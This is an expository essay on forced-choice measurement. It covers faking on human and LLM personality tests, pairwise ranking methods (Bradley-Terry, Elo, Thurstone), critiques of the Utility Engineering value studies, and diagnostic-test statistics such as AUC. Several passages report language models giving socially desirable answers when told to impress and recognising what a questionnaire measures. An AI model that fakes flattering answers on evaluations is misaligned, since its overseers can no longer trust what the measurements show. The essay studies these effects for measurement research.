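Most evidence suggests that forced choice reduces faking without eliminating it, but estimates of the reduction vary widely. Martínez and Salgado describe one study in which faking raised scores by 0.96 standard deviations with ratings and 0.26 with forced choice, another in which the increases were 0.41 and 0.24, and a third that found similar effects in both formats. An early meta-analysis put the forced-choice effect at 0.40 when different people gave the honest and faked answers, and 0.58 when the same people gave both. These effects were only about a fifth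 smaller than those with ratings.

The largest earlier meta-analysis found much smaller effects, such as 0.23 for conscientiousness. But over 120,000 of its participants came from one study, in which the supposedly honest group took the questionnaire alongside real selection tests. People in that group probably thought their answers counted, so both groups had a reason to fake, and the small difference between them is weak evidence that the format prevents faking.

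Martínez and Salgado's meta-analysis covers 82 samples and 106,266 people. For conscientiousness, faking raised scores by 1.27 standard deviations on fully ipsative questionnaires, but by 0.49 on quasi-ipsative ones, where people's totals can differ. They criticise earlier meta-analyses for not correcting for measurement error. This correction makes effects larger, so the 1.27 isn't directly comparable with the figures for ratings. Still, it is no evidence that fully ipsative tests protect the trait that employers tend to want most. One plausible reason for the large effect is that applicants can gain points for conscientiousness by giving them up on traits that matter less for the job. Faking was weaker among real applicants than in experiments.

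### Forced choice for language models

Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement*, gave both kinds of questionnaire to six models: GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and two small open models, GLM-4-9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The questionnaires measured the Big Five personality traits (agreeableness, conscientiousness, extraversion, neuroticism and openness to experience). Forced choice separated the models more clearly, and its scores depended less on temperature. Neither result shows that forced-choice scores are more accurate, because position bias could produce both. Models may differ in position bias, which would separate their scores, and a strong position bias persists at any ordinary temperature.

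*Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) tested faking directly in nine models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, and two smaller models from each developer. Each model played 50 invented people, whose levels on the Big Five were known because the researchers had assigned them. In the prompt, the researchers described each person with phrases ranging from "a bit" to "extremely", then told the model either to answer honestly or to make a really good impression.

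To match the statements, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated how desirable each one was for an adult, 30 times each, on a scale from 1 to 9. On a separate set of 100 adjectives, each model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.95. An optimisation program then chose 30 pairs of statements about different traits. The average gap in desirability within a pair was 0.03 and the largest was 0.18. For example, "Get chores done right away" and "Make friends easily" both scored 8.07.

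The models rated all 60 statements from 1 to 7, and separately compared the two statements in each pair on another seven-point scale, where 1 meant the left statement was much more accurate, 7 meant the right one was, and 4 meant they were about the same. This is called graded forced choice, although a model can avoid choosing by answering 4. The researchers scored both formats with item response theory.

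They measured faking as the average change in a trait's score between the two instructions, divided by the standard deviation of that change across the 50 people. All 45 combinations of model and trait shifted significantly in the desirable direction with ratings, but only four did with matched pairs. Averaged over the traits, the effect was above 0.5 for most models with ratings and typically below 0.5 with pairs. These numbers aren't comparable with most of the human figures above, where the change is divided by the spread of the scores. On Okada's measure, even a small change counts as a large effect if it is nearly the same for everyone.

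Correlations between assigned and estimated traits were generally somewhat lower with forced-choice pairs than with ratings, though most were still at least 0.50. Part of the difference may come from having less data, since each model gave 60 ratings but only 30 comparisons.

The drop from 45 significant shifts to four overstates the improvement. With 50 people and a correction for so many tests, an effect has to reach about 0.5 to be significant, so moderate faking could remain in the other 41 combinations. The recovery correlations come from the honest condition, so they don't show whether the invented people kept their distinct profiles when the model was told to impress. If it had answered "about the same" to every pair, those profiles would have been lost, but the average change could still have been close to zero.

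A more basic problem is that the questionnaire's mixed pairs, which combine a positively and a negatively keyed statement, all involve neuroticism. Thurstonian scoring requires such pairs, and twelve of the 30 are mixed. One of them pairs "Respect others" with "Remain calm under pressure". Staying calm is negatively keyed because it indicates low neuroticism, but both statements are flattering. If we reverse the neuroticism scale and call it calmness, every pair in the questionnaire compares statements keyed the same way.

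Such pairs mostly measure differences between traits. A model faking a good impression raises all five desirable traits at once, and if they rise equally, the change largely cancels out in every pair. The small effects may therefore partly mean that the questionnaire can't detect a general improvement, whether faked or real. This would also limit how well the questionnaire can recover the assigned traits. With the trait correlations that the researchers gave the invented people, even a perfect measure of the differences alone would correlate with each assigned trait at only about 0.74.

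### Questions with a recognisable purpose

Desirability matching doesn't prevent a model from working out what a questionnaire measures. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked seven open models whether items measured particular traits or values. They scored the answers with F1, which equals 1 only if a model finds every correct match and claims no false ones. The average F1 was between 0.69 and 0.83 on four established questionnaires, but 0.09 on realistic replies to users' questions. Earlier research had linked these replies to the same traits and values, but with correlations as low as 0.30 in human ratings, and this loose relationship may explain some of the gap.

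Song and colleagues then rewrote the items of two questionnaires to make their purpose less obvious. For instance, they replaced "is talkative" with a description of someone who keeps a conversation going when others have nothing left to say. In the original personality questionnaire, the trait an item was meant to measure explained 49% of the variation in the models' answers. After the rewrite it explained 24%, compared with about 9% for randomly assigned traits. The drop was smaller in a questionnaire about values, from 53% to 43%, and could have been due to chance. The rewritten items are narrower, so people's answers might become less consistent too. But the results suggest that models' consistency on personality tests depends considerably on recognising the trait in the wording.

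### Does the human correction carry over?

Martínez and Salgado define faking as intentional distortion meant to gain an advantage. This definition assumes that the person has a more accurate answer to give. A language model trained to give approved answers may have no other profile to hide. The training may have changed only its answers to questionnaires, or it may also have changed how the model treats users. Desirability matching reduces a bias in the first case, but in the second it removes evidence of a real tendency.

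Song and colleagues found some support for the first possibility. They compared four models before and after instruction tuning, which trains a text predictor to act as an assistant. On questionnaires, scores for socially approved traits and values rose in 11 of 12 comparisons. The researchers also measured the probabilities of realistic replies that express these traits and values. Those probabilities rose in seven comparisons and fell in five. So at least part of the socially approved profile seems specific to questionnaires, although the probabilities of prewritten replies may not match what a model would write itself.

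Comparing a model's answers under honest and flattering instructions can't reliably show how much it fakes. If a model already gives the most approved answers when told to be honest, its answers can't become more flattering, so it would seem not to fake at all. Okada and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning personalities, many of them unflattering. But their experiment measures how well a questionnaire recovers a role described in the prompt, not what the model tends to do without one.

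The desirability ratings may also need to change. Okada's judges rated what is desirable in an adult, while developers train a model to be a good assistant. Doing chores promptly and making friends easily may be equally desirable in a person, but an assistant's training probably favours the first. A model could then choose the approved answer even when the judges rated both options equally, as the applicant for the accounting job could.

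Whether to match options depends on what a preference test is for. In the earlier experiment with twelve tasks, both models favoured designing a deep-sea creature over engineering a lethal virus. An auditor who wants to know whether a model avoids harmful work needs unequal pairs like this one. A researcher who wants to know what kind of work a model favours should compare tasks that the model's developers would approve of equally, since otherwise approval alone could decide the choice.

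## When do many choices add up to a ranking?

A forced choice compares two options, but researchers often want to rank hundreds. They collect choices between many pairs, estimate a strength for each option and sort the options by strength. This produces a ranking even when the choices contradict one another, so researchers have to test separately whether a single ranking describes the choices well.

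### From wins to strengths

Suppose we show a model every pair of four animals 100 times, 50 times in each order. It picks the owl over the dolphin, the dolphin over the cat, and the cat over the owl, each 60% of the time. It usually picks each of them over the newt. Preferences are transitive if favouring A over B and B over C implies favouring A over C. The model's preferences among the owl, dolphin and cat are not transitive because they form a cycle.

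To fit a Bradley-Terry model, software searches for the strengths that make the observed choices most probable. At those strengths, each animal's expected number of wins equals its actual number. The owl won 190 of its 300 comparisons, the dolphin 180, the cat 170 and the newt 60. If we set the newt's strength to 1, the owl's is 4.48, the dolphin's 4.01 and the cat's 3.59.

| Pair | Observed share for the first animal | Share predicted by the fit |
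|---|---|---|
| Owl, dolphin | 60% | 53% |
| Dolphin, cat | 60% | 53% |
| Owl, cat | 40% | 55% |
| Owl, newt | 90% | 82% |
| Dolphin, newt | 80% | 80% |
| Cat, newt | 70% | 78% |

The ranking is owl, dolphin, cat, newt, although the model usually chose the cat over the owl. The owl, dolphin and cat each won half of their comparisons with one another, so only their results against the newt separate them. The totals and fitted strengths would be the same if the model had followed the cycle 100% of the time instead of 60%.

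Elo ratings, which come from chess, use one result at a time. Every option starts with the same rating, and after each comparison

new rating = old rating + *k* × (result − expected result).

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The expected result is 1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400)), where *d* is the opponent's rating minus the option's own. *k* sets how far one comparison can move a rating. Suppose the owl, dolphin and cat start at 1,000, *k* is 32, and each wins one comparison in the cycle. If the cat's win over the owl comes last, the owl finishes last with 998.5. If the owl's win over the dolphin comes last, the owl finishes first with 1,000.8. The order of the comparisons doesn't affect Bradley-Terry and Thurstone fits, because they use all the results at once.

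### Testing the fit

The simplest test compares the predicted shares with the observed ones. With 100 answers per pair, chance typically moves a share by about 5 points, but the prediction for the owl and the cat is off by 15. A goodness-of-fit test on all six pairs gives a chi-square of about 22 with three degrees of freedom, far above the usual cutoff of 7.8.

A stricter test is to leave some pairs out of the fit and then predict them. If we leave out the owl-cat pair, the fit to the other five pairs predicts that the owl wins 73% of the time, but it actually wins 40%.

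Researchers usually summarise such tests by accuracy, the share of comparisons won by the option with the higher fitted strength. Accuracy can be high even when the choices contain a cycle. The full fit above predicts the usual winner in five of the six pairs, an accuracy of 83%, and no ranking could do better. In a larger set of items, a few cycles would hardly lower the accuracy.

A model's choices can be coherent even when the fit's accuracy is low. If the model picks one option over another 60% of the time, even a perfect fit will correctly predict only 60% of its answers to that comparison.

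In a post on the forum LessWrong, a researcher who signs as Tim fitted Bradley-Terry strengths to 3,302 values, such as "legal justice". The data came from 43,960 questions that each set two values against each other, and the model's answer was graded on how far it expressed each one. Accuracy on held-out questions ranged from 62.4% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 88.1% for xAI's Grok-4. The method ranked all the values for both models, but o4-mini's ranking predicts its answers only a little better than chance. That may be because o4-mini seldom favours one value strongly, or because each value appears in only about 27 questions on average, too few for a precise estimate.

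### Comparing two rankings

Spearman's rank correlation, used earlier to compare stated and revealed values, depends on how far each item moves between two rankings. If *d* is the difference between an item's two positions and there are *n* items without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 × (the sum of *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

Kendall's rank correlation counts pairs. If the two rankings agree on the order of *C* pairs and disagree on *D*,

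τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*).

Kendall's τ has the same range as Spearman's ρ but is easier to interpret, because (1 + τ)/2 is the share of pairs that the two rankings put in the same order.

Suppose a different wording changes our ranking to dolphin, owl, cat, newt. Two animals have each moved one place, so ρ is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. The rankings agree on five of the six pairs, so τ is 0.67. Both correlations are high even though the model's favourite has changed. With only four items, they are also weak evidence of agreement, since four of the 24 possible orders would give a ρ of at least 0.8. With twenty animals, swapping the top two leaves ρ at 0.998. If the owl instead falls from first to fifth and the next four animals each move up a place, ρ is still 0.985. Anyone who cares about the favourite should therefore report both the correlation and how often first place changes.

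Different algorithms can produce different rankings from the same choices. Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *Ranking Unraveled*, applied four algorithms to people's votes on which chatbot gave the better answer. Besides Elo and Bradley-Terry, they used Glicko, which adds a measure of uncertainty to each Elo rating, and a Markov chain, in which imaginary walkers move from model to model, usually to the one that won the vote.

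One dataset, from the public voting site Chatbot Arena, had 244,978 comparisons among 57 models. Some models appeared in fewer than 1,000 comparisons and others in more than 30,000. The algorithms' rankings correlated with one another at 0.74 to 0.94. In the smaller SLAM dataset, each of 11 models had about 500 comparisons, and the correlations were 0.89 to 0.99. When all models have been compared about equally often, an algorithm can do little more than sort them by number of wins.

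The best algorithm for the uneven Arena data depends on the aim. Daynauth and colleagues looked at triples in which one model usually beat a second, which usually beat a third. Bradley-Terry ranked 77% of these triples in the right order, compared with 68% for Elo, 57% for Glicko and 51% for the Markov chain. A random ranking would get a sixth of them right. But Elo was best at predicting unseen votes, with an F1 score of 0.90 compared with 0.82 for Bradley-Terry. Elo was also the most sensitive to its settings, and worked best with a *k* below the usual 32.

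### *Utility Engineering*

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) make the most ambitious claim about rankings of this kind. They wrote 500 outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. The models had to answer "A" or "B". In most experiments, the researchers gave a model each prompt ten times at a temperature of 1.0, and they combined the answers from both orders of the two outcomes.

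With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 pairs, and asking about all of them would take too many queries. A program started with a random selection of pairs and fitted a Thurstone model. It then chose new pairs whose outcomes had similar estimated utilities and few comparisons so far, and refitted the model. The fitted model gave each outcome its own average utility and noise level.

Models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, were more decisive and produced fewer cycles, and their fitted utilities predicted held-out choices more accurately. In the largest models, the probability of a cycle was below 1%. Random choices would produce a cycle in 25% of triples, because two of the eight possible sets of winners are cyclic. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have value systems in a meaningful sense, and that these become more coherent with scale.

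The researchers also checked whether the wording was responsible. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the utilities stayed highly correlated when they translated the questions into six other languages, added typos, relabelled the options, rephrased the questions or put them after a long software task.

Autenrieth (2026) later used the method on a newer model, GPT-5.1, in *How AI Systems Think About Education*. He had the model compare 144 descriptions of how an AI tutor might behave, asking about each of the 10,296 pairs ten times. He reports that 99.78% of the sampled triples had no cycles and that the fitted utilities matched 92.79% of the model's preferences.

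The way he built the items makes these figures less impressive. A third of the descriptions followed a sound teaching principle, a third were neutral and a third violated one. A model could always favour the sound descriptions over the neutral ones and the neutral ones over the violations, but choose arbitrarily within each group. Cycles could then occur only among three descriptions from the same group, and about 97.3% of all triples would still have none. GPT-5.1 did better than that, but most of its transitivity could come from telling good teaching from bad. The outcomes in *Utility Engineering* also include many easy comparisons, such as a kayak against an asteroid, so a low cycle rate there doesn't show that the finer distinctions are stable.

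Decoding affects the cycle rate too. In *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, Jee and Shaw (2026) had eight models each make 20,000 choices between pairs from a list of 200 films. Between 3.8 and 12.7% of the triples they could check were cycles. Random draws from the fitted Bradley-Terry strengths would have produced 16 to 20%, so Jee and Shaw conclude that the models are more coherent than Bradley-Terry assumes. But they set the temperature to zero, where a model with one fixed ordering and no position bias would always pick the film it ranks higher and produce no cycles. Some of the choices therefore don't fit a single ordering. Position bias may be the reason, because the study randomised the order of the films instead of showing each pair both ways.

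### Objections to the utilities

In *Utility Engineering*, on pairs without a confident preference, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B", regardless of the order of the outcomes. Critics took this position bias as a sign that the preferences were weak or an artefact of the format. Mazeika and colleagues reply that a model forced to choose uses a fixed letter to express indifference. As evidence, they report that the utilities predict held-out choices much better when the data average both orders.

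That evidence is suggestive, but averaging over both orders should improve the fit under either explanation. If a model always answers "A" and we record only one order, the model appears to strongly prefer whichever outcome came first. Removing such false preferences would improve the fit even if the model had never compared the outcomes. A better test would be to estimate the two outcomes' utilities from their other comparisons. If the model is indifferent between them, those utilities should be close.

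Another dispute concerns the paper's most widely quoted result, that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The researchers didn't ask the model to make such a trade. They estimated utilities for saving various numbers of people from each country, then fitted a curve of the form

utility = *a* × ln(*N*) + *b*,

where *N* is the number of people. The exchange rate comes from finding the numbers at which two countries' curves have the same height.

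The logarithm can turn a mild preference into a large ratio. Suppose *a* is 0.2 for both countries and the noise in each utility has a standard deviation of one. If the model picks one country over the other 63% of the time when the numbers of lives are equal, the exchange rate is ten to one. The ratio is large because *a* is small, which means the number of lives hardly affects the choice. That is odd, but it is different from a strong preference between nationalities.

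Critics also argue that a model may not interpret the question as a trade. The prompt describes each option as an observation about the state of the world and has the model choose which state it would prefer, without specifying that the people in the other option will die. A model could treat the options as two pieces of news and pick the more welcome or surprising one. Stating who lives and who dies in each option would remove this ambiguity.

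### Several orderings in one model

Chawla and colleagues challenge the assumption that a model has one ordering with noise around it. They tested seven open-weight models on four sets of 50 items. Two sets had right answers, with models choosing which of two American cities has more people or which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. For the other two sets, models chose which of two jokes was funnier or which of two people a runaway car should hit. The people in these dilemmas came from the Moral Machine, a large online experiment. Each model saw every pair in both orders and in four wordings, with random letters as labels.

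Chawla and colleagues tested for strong stochastic transitivity, a stronger condition than the absence of cycles. If the owl beats the dolphin 70% of the time and the dolphin beats the cat 80%, the owl should beat the cat at least 80% of the time. This condition holds in every choice model that adds the same kind of independent noise to each option's strength. They measured how far the choices fell short of it on average, then simulated how large the shortfall would be if the model had a single ordering. About the noise, the simulation assumed only that a larger gap between two items' average win rates never makes the better one less likely to win.

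The actual shortfall was larger than the simulated one for nearly every model and dataset. It was still larger when measured with one wording and one order at a time, so pooling different prompts doesn't explain the difference.

They conclude that no single ordering can explain the choices, but the test doesn't rule out the Thurstone model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted. That model allows some options to be noisier than others, which can break the condition. Suppose the owl's average utility is 2, the dolphin's 1 and the newt's 0, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 for the owl and dolphin and 3 for the newt. The owl then beats the dolphin 99% of the time but the newt only 75%, even though the ordering of their average utilities stays fixed.

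Unequal noise can't produce a true cycle, however, because the option with the higher average always wins more than half the time. Chawla and colleagues give an example of a cycle from GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model from OpenAI. It chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly chose to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. Repeated cycles like this are better evidence against a single ordering than the average shortfall is.

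Their alternative is a mixture of orderings. For each answer, the model behaves as if it first picked one of up to five orderings at random, each with its own probability. With some further probability, it then chooses either option with equal chance. Otherwise, it follows Bradley-Terry with that ordering's strengths.

Such a mixture can produce our cycle. Suppose a model uses three orderings equally often: owl, dolphin, cat; dolphin, cat, owl; and cat, owl, dolphin. Two of the three place the owl above the dolphin, two place the dolphin above the cat, and two place the cat above the owl. The model therefore makes each of these choices 67% of the time, or 60% if it picks at random for 40% of its answers. But any one ordering agrees with at most two of the three choices, so under a mixture their shares can't add up to more than 200%. A mixture therefore can't explain a model that follows the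 cycle every time, because its shares would add up to 300%.

To test the mixture, Chawla and colleagues left out a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. The mixture usually predicted at least as well as a single ordering. The gains were largest for the Moral Machine and half-lives, and small or absent for city populations and jokes.

The estimated number of orderings varied widely. On the Moral Machine, it was close to five for DeepSeek-R1 14B and exactly one for Gemma 4 31B. The same method found three orderings in people's answers. The most common, with 59% of the weight, favored children and pregnant women, much as Gemma 4's did. Another, with 26%, favored doctors and executives.

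The factual questions also produced orderings like these, so they may not reflect competing value systems. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among American cities by population in two of its orderings and 41st in its main one. Denver is actually 19th. This looks like unstable knowledge about one city. Chawla and colleagues accept that factual mixtures reflect confusion, and that they have no independent check on what any ordering represents. They also can't separate a mixture from noise that is correlated between items.

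Some of the inconsistencies must have a cause other than a mixture of orderings. On half-lives, OLMo 3 7B had one of the largest shortfalls in the study, but the fit found only one ordering. On all four datasets, Gemma 4 had more violations than a single ordering should produce, but the fit found only one ordering on three of them.

### Task rankings and the option to decline

Anthropic's system cards apply pairwise ranking to tasks that a model might carry out. A ranking alone doesn't show which tasks the model would rather decline, but adding an opt-out does, as "Do nothing" did in the earlier twelve-task experiment.

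If we replace the newt in our example with an opt-out and the other animals with tasks, the favourite task beats opting out 82% of the time and the third-placed task 78% of the time. All three tasks are clearly acceptable, and the differences between them are small compared with their lead over the opt-out. But the same ranking of tasks could have come from strengths of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 against the opt-out's 1, in which case the model would prefer to decline every task.

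The opt-out can also affect the order of the tasks. In the example, the results against the fourth option decided which of the other three came first. If a model declines a task for a reason other than preference, such as a safety rule triggered by a single word, that can lower the task's rank. A researcher can check for this by fitting the strengths with and without the opt-out and comparing the orders.

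### Does the ranking survive a new prompt?

Changing the wording of the question affected Jee and Shaw's film rankings little more than running the test again did. When they repeated the whole procedure with the same wording, the rankings from different runs had average correlations of 0.83 to 0.93, depending on the model. Four of the models were also asked which film they preferred, liked more or found closer to their taste, and the resulting rankings had average correlations of 0.84 to 0.88.

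In a fourth wording, the question was which film the model would recommend to a general audience. The resulting rankings correlated with those from the other wordings at only about 0.26 to 0.31. A person may also love a slow black-and-white drama and recommend something else to strangers, so the difference isn't necessarily an inconsistency. But the main finding, that all eight models favoured critically acclaimed films over commercial hits, may not carry over to the recommendations that users ask for.

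Value rankings can also shift. In *Probing the Plasticity and Correlation of LLM Value Systems*, Tang, Pan and colleagues (2026) tried to change the rankings of eight models with six kinds of prompt: direct instructions, scoring rubrics, examples, scenarios, persuasion and personas. Scenarios worked best. The rankings of large models were much easier to change than those of small ones.

This result can be consistent with the finding by Mazeika and colleagues that larger models have more coherent preferences. They measured coherence across choices made under one prompt, while Tang and colleagues measured what happens when a prompt is meant to change the model's values. A larger model may be better at following such a prompt, so its choices could be highly coherent both before and after the change but produce different rankings. The robustness checks in *Utility Engineering* don't address this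 possibility, because they changed the language and format of the question without asking the model to adopt other values.

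## What would it take to validate a preference score like a clinical test?

A model's choices can form a stable ranking that is still a poor measure of the preference we wanted to study. Similarly, a new blood test can give the same reading every time without detecting the disease, so medical researchers compare its results with the best available diagnosis. They have learned a good deal about how such comparisons go wrong.

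### Comparing a test with a diagnosis

The target condition is what a test should detect, and the reference standard is the best available way to establish whether a patient has it. For the stomach bacterium *H. pylori*, the standard may combine a culture, a tissue sample and a chemical test.

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) gives an example with 220 people.

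| | Have the condition | Don't have it |
|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 44 | 1 |
| Test negative | 7 | 168 |

The sensitivity is 44/51, or 86%, and the specificity is 168/169, or 99%. Neither figure means much without the other, because a test that is always positive has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero. The sensitivity is also fairly uncertain (95% confidence interval 74 to 93%) because only 51 people had the condition.

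A test should also be repeatable, giving the same result when the same laboratory tests the same sample again. For a yes-or-no test, repeatability depends on how many cases lie near the cut-off. Suppose a preference test classifies a model as an owl-lover if at least 20% of its answers name the owl. A model whose underlying share is exactly 20% will pass about half the time, while a model at 60% will almost always pass. A repeatable result can still be wrong, as when a model with a position lock answers "B" in every run, whatever the options are.

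Finally, researchers need to try the test on the kind of people it is for. A study that compares very healthy people with severely ill ones leaves out the intermediate cases, which are usually the hardest to diagnose. This makes the test look more accurate than it is, a problem called spectrum bias.

Medical sources disagree about how far sensitivity and specificity carry over between groups of patients. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treats them as stable for practical purposes. *STARD 2015*, a checklist for reporting accuracy studies (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), considers it well established that both measures vary with how patients present and which tests those patients have already had. *The predictive receiver operating characteristic curve for the joint assessment* explains that the measures are independent of how common a disease is only if nothing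 except the disease affects the result. Preference tests clearly don't meet that condition. The student model that named the wolf in 98% of its answers under one system prompt and 1% under another would pass or fail depending on the prompt.

### Why AUC is a forced-choice score

Many tests return a number, so someone has to choose a cut-off. *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982) uses 109 brain scans that one reader rated from 1 (definitely normal) to 5 (definitely abnormal).

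| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58 normal scans | 33 | 6 | 6 | 11 | 2 |
| 51 abnormal scans | 3 | 2 | 2 | 11 | 33 |

If only a 5 counts as positive, the sensitivity is 65% and the specificity 97%. If a 4 also counts, the sensitivity rises to 86% and the specificity falls to 78%. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting sensitivity against the false-positive rate (one minus specificity) at every cut-off. AUC is the area under this curve.

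The area under the curve is the share of normal-abnormal pairs in which the abnormal scan has the higher rating, with ties counted as half. To see why, we can divide the area into 58 vertical strips of equal width, one for each normal scan, starting with the most suspicious. As the cut-off falls past a normal scan's rating, the curve moves one strip to the right. Its height there is the share of abnormal scans rated higher than that normal scan. Adding up the strips averages this share over all the normal scans, which gives the share for all pairs.

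A normal scan rated 1 ranks below 48 abnormal scans and ties with three. Each tie counts as half a correct pair, so the scan contributes 49.5 correct pairs. The 58 normal scans together contribute 2,642 correct pairs out of 58 × 51 = 2,958 possible pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.893.

Suppose the reader sees one normal and one abnormal scan side by side and has to say which is abnormal. A reader who always picks the more suspicious scan, and guesses when they tie, will be right 89.3% of the time. This equality between AUC and the proportion correct in a two-option forced choice goes back to the psychologist David Green (1964), and also appears in his 1966 book with John Swets. It holds whatever the shape of the score distributions. But the observer must have no bias towards either position, as Micheyl and Dai note in their statement of the theorem.

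AUC is therefore a ranking score. It depends only on the order of the cases, so it would be the same if the reader's five ratings were 1, 2, 3, 50 and 1,000.

We can also read a forced-choice preference as an AUC. In Thurstone's model, the owl wins whenever its fluctuating utility is higher than the dolphin's. If the two fluctuations are independent, a 75% preference for the owl means an AUC of 0.75 between the owl's utilities and the dolphin's. Unlike the scan reader's 89.3%, that 75% isn't an accuracy, because neither animal is the correct answer.

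### What AUC leaves out

A test can rank patients correctly and still give them the wrong probabilities. A test is calibrated if, among patients to whom it gives a 20% risk, about 20% develop the disease. Halving every predicted risk would ruin the calibration but leave AUC unchanged. Cook argues in *Use and Misuse of the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve in Risk Prediction* (2007) that calibration matters as much as ranking when doctors predict future illness. Adding a new marker to a test may hardly change AUC, yet raise one patient's estimated ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease from 8% to 24%, which would change the recommended treatment.

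Preference tests have a similar problem. Suppose every model trained to favour owls names them in 10.2% of answers, and every other model names them in 10.1%. A test that measured these shares exactly would have an AUC of 1, even though no user would notice the difference.

AUC also combines all the cut-offs, including ones nobody would use. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, notes that it can mislead when two tests' ROC curves cross, since one test is then better at strict cut-offs and the other at lenient ones. He considers AUC's treatment of the severity of errors a more serious flaw.

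Suppose a test gives each patient a calibrated probability of disease. Let *c* be the cost of a false alarm, on a scale where a false alarm and a missed case together cost 1. The cheapest policy is to treat every patient whose probability is above *c*. If *R*(*c*) is the average cost of the errors under this policy and π is the share of patients with the disease, then

AUC = 1 − (the average of *R*(*c*)) / (2π(1 − π)).

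*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) gives this version of Hand's result. The average uses values of *c* distributed like the test's own scores. If most of a test's scores are near 10%, its AUC mainly reflects the needs of someone who considers a missed case nine times as bad as a false alarm. AUC therefore assesses tests with different scores for different needs, even though the harm of a missed case doesn't depend on which test a hospital uses.

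Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri dispute Hand's conclusion in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*. According to *Visualization of Tradeoff in Evaluation* (2015), AUC's defenders find his assumptions unnatural and show that AUC is consistent under slightly different ones, without guessing a distribution of costs. Hand's objection also has a limited scope. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012), which supports Hand, applies it to decisions that depend only on a case's own score and a threshold. An auditor who has time to examine only ten of 200 models will take the ten with the highest scores, so the decision about each model also depends on the others' scores. A ranking measure suits this case better, though AUC gives no special weight to the top of the list.

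*Statistics Notes*, a series of short guides for doctors, defends AUC on more practical grounds. A test that can't separate sick people from healthy ones is useless at any cut-off, so it makes sense to check AUC first and choose the cut-off afterwards. *Assessing the performance of prediction models* (Steyerberg, Vickers and colleagues, 2010) also treats ranking and calibration as separate properties with separate measures. Cook co-wrote that paper, so her criticism is compatible with using AUC only to measure ranking.

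Halligan, Altman and Mallett (2015) point out that AUC doesn't account for how common the condition is or how much harm each type of error does. They propose measuring net benefit instead, which weighs the cases a test detects against the harm of its false alarms.

A single AUC can also hide differences between groups, as *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025) explains. Suppose we test equal numbers of owl-trained and ordinary models in English and in Korean. In English, the owl-trained models score 30 to 40% and the ordinary ones 10 to 20%. In Korean, both kinds of model score 40 points higher. The test separates them perfectly within each language, but the pooled AUC is only 0.75 because every ordinary model in Korean outscores every owl-trained model in English.

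### Nine to one, and 8.3%

A doctor who sees a positive test result wants to know how likely the patient is to have the disease. This probability is called the positive predictive value, and it depends heavily on how common the disease is.

Suppose a test has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and 1% of people have the disease. Out of 10,000 people, 100 have it and 90 of them test positive. But 990 of the 9,900 people without it also test positive. The positive predictive value is 90/(90 + 990), or 8.3%, so eleven out of twelve positive results are false positives.

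We can get the same figure from odds. The test's likelihood ratio is the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate, here 0.9/0.1, or 9. A positive result multiplies the odds of disease by this ratio, from 1:99 to 9:99. By the rule of thumb in *Medical Diagnostic Tests*, a likelihood ratio between 5 and 10 is strong evidence, but a rare disease can still be improbable after a positive result.

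Tests for glanders, a bacterial disease of horses, show how much prevalence matters. *Evaluation of the comparative accuracy of the complement fixation test, Western blot* reports a likelihood ratio of 26.9 for one established test. If 3% of horses are infected, 45% of the test's positive results are correct. If 0.1% are infected, a rate the paper describes as typical, only 2.6% of positive results are correct. In the study's sample, 7.9% of the animals had the disease, so about 70% of positive results would be correct.

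As noted earlier, 8.3% is also how often a model following Luce's rule picks an option from a list of 100 if that option beats each rival nine times out of ten. The results match because both calculations give one item a weight of 9 and each of the other 99 a weight of 1, so that item's share is 9/108.

But the two 8.3% figures measure different things. For the medical test, it is the probability that a patient who tests positive has the disease, so the other eleven in twelve positive results are mistakes. For the choice model, it is how often an answer appears, and the other answers aren't mistakes. More evidence can settle the patient's diagnosis. If a second test with the same accuracy and independent errors is also positive, the probability of disease rises to 45%. Asking the model again helps us estimate how often it gives its favourite answer, but doesn't make that answer more frequent.

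### Scoring worse than chance

Some people fake a loss of memory, sight or intelligence, perhaps to get compensation or avoid prison. *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) describes how a forced-choice test can expose them. The examiner repeatedly offers one correct and one incorrect answer. A person with a real impairment has to guess and gets about half right. Someone who scores far below half must be recognizing the right answers and avoiding them.

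In *Effectiveness of the forced-choice coin test for detecting malingering*, Tsuji (2023) used this reasoning with a theft suspect who seemed to have an intellectual disability. Tsuji asked him which of two small sets of coins was worth more, and he chose the wrong set every time in more than ten trials. Someone guessing would get ten in a row wrong only about 0.1% of the time.

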